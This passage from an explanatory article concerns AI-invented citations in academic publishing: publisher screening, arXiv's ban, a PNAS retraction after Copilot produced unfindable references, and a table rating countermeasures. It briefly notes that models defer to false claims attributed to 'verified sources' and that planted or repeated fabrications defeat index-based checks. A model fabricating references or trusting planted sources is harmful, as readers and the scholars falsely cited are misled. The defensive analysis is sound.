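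Rules about honest writing don't make a model better at judging what it reads. The Model Spec tells models to ignore commands in retrieved documents by default, but this rule doesn't cover a false claim attributed to a "verified source". Removing a direction from a model's internal activations and retraining against repetition have both reduced deference in small experiments, but neither is ready for general use.

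### Screening and penalties

Publishers can check for invented references whichever model produced the text. Topaz and colleagues recommend automatic checks before peer review, when errors are still easy to correct. Some publishers already check references automatically. The Chinese article *谁的锅？* ("Whose fault is it?"; 李 and 梅, 2026) relays what several publishers told the news site STAT. The *Science* journals use automated tools and had found no false references in their published papers. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* also had tools for verifying references, while PLOS was still looking for a suitable one.

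These statements come from the publishers, not from a trial. A publisher could run a simple trial by screening a random half of its submissions and counting the invented references that appear in print from each half. The main drawback of screening is the time editors spend on false alarms. It also misses citations to real works that don't support the claims they are cited for.

arXiv has added a penalty. Authors can lose the right to submit for a year if there is "incontrovertible evidence" that they didn't check text from a language model, for example because the paper contains hallucinated references or leftover comments from the model. Afterwards, a peer-reviewed venue must accept their papers before arXiv will. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, announced this in a thread on X and confirmed it to *Nature*. Tay notes that it was not on a formal policy page.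 Nobody has yet published evidence of its effect.

Retraction tends to be slow. In July 2026, *PNAS* retracted a commentary on the ageing brain published more than nine months earlier. According to 李 and 梅, the authors had asked Microsoft Copilot to turn a list of PubMed identifiers into formatted references and hadn't checked the result. Most of the dozen or so references couldn't be found in public databases. The article also broke the journal's rules by including an AI-generated figure.

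The authors had started with identifiers. An ordinary reference manager would have looked up each one and copied the record, but they used a program that writes plausible text. Requiring authors to export references from a database would have prevented the error and taken less work than a retraction.

A retraction notice also doesn't reach the real people whose names appear on invented works. In March 2026, the editor of *Disability Studies Quarterly* emailed six scholars whom an article had falsely cited, apologised and told them the article had been retracted. One of them, the Harvard historian of science Sarah Richardson, told Retraction Watch (*Above and beyond*, 2026) that the editor had handled it in an "exceptionally thoughtful and caring manner". Such emails take little effort and let scholars disown an invented paper before others start citing it under their names.

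### Careless authors and deliberate deceivers

Penalties for invented references mostly fall on careless people. A deliberate deceiver can run a free reference checker before submitting, replace whatever it flags, and cite real papers that don't support the claim. A paper mill can submit under other names after a ban. Those caught will often be newcomers, since Zhao and colleagues found that papers with invented references tend to have less experienced authors.

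The results of Zhao and colleagues suggest that carelessness causes most of the problem. An invented reference misleads readers whether or not its author meant it to. In a commentary in *The Lancet*, Howard Bauchner of Boston University argued that authors are responsible for their references and that journals should retract any paper with a fabricated one.

The reply is convincing as a case for making authors check, but less so as a case for severe punishment. Suppose that checking a reference list takes two hours, that a ban would cost the author the equivalent of 200 hours, and that 1 in 50 unchecked lists contains an invention. An author who cares only about saving time will then check only if the chance of detection is above 50%:

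1/50 × chance of detection × 200 hours > 2 hours

Doubling the ban would lower that threshold to 25%, but a ban of any length does little if hardly anyone gets caught. Automatic screening raises the chance of detection for everyone and lets honest authors fix a mistake before publication. It makes sense to screen first and reserve bans for authors who ignore a warning or submit several papers with invented references.

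Screening makes it slightly harder for people to deceive deliberately, but exposing them usually requires someone to read the cited source or investigate who is behind it, as OpenAI did with the front institutes.

### Error, instruction and repetition

The measures differ most in how they handle fabrications made on request and repeated fabrications. These ratings are judgements based on how each measure works, because few of the combinations have been tested directly.

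| Measure | Model's error | Invention on request | Repeated fabrication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advance warning to readers | Some help if it makes them check | Some help if it makes them check | Little, because a search may find more copies |
| References inserted by code | Strong | None if the person can use another tool | Weak if the index holds a false record |
| Passage shown beside the claim | Helps with unsupported citations | None if the person can use another tool | Weak, because the planted source supports the claim |
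| Declining without a source | Strong if the model follows the rule | None if the person can use another tool | None once a false source turns up |
| Developers' written rules | Some help | Some help, but not with altered open models | Little |
| Screening before publication | Strong for works that don't exist | Moderate, because deceivers can screen too | Moderate, because some indexes list missing works |
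| Bans and retractions | Moderate if detection is likely | Weak | Some help if notices reach the copies |

Defences are weakest against fabrications that have been repeated, because most of the measures rely on what the index or the web already contains. Google Scholar could label records drawn only from other papers' reference lists, so that a nonexistent paper would no longer look like an ordinary work. AI tools could pass retraction notices on to users and count copies of the same claim as one source.
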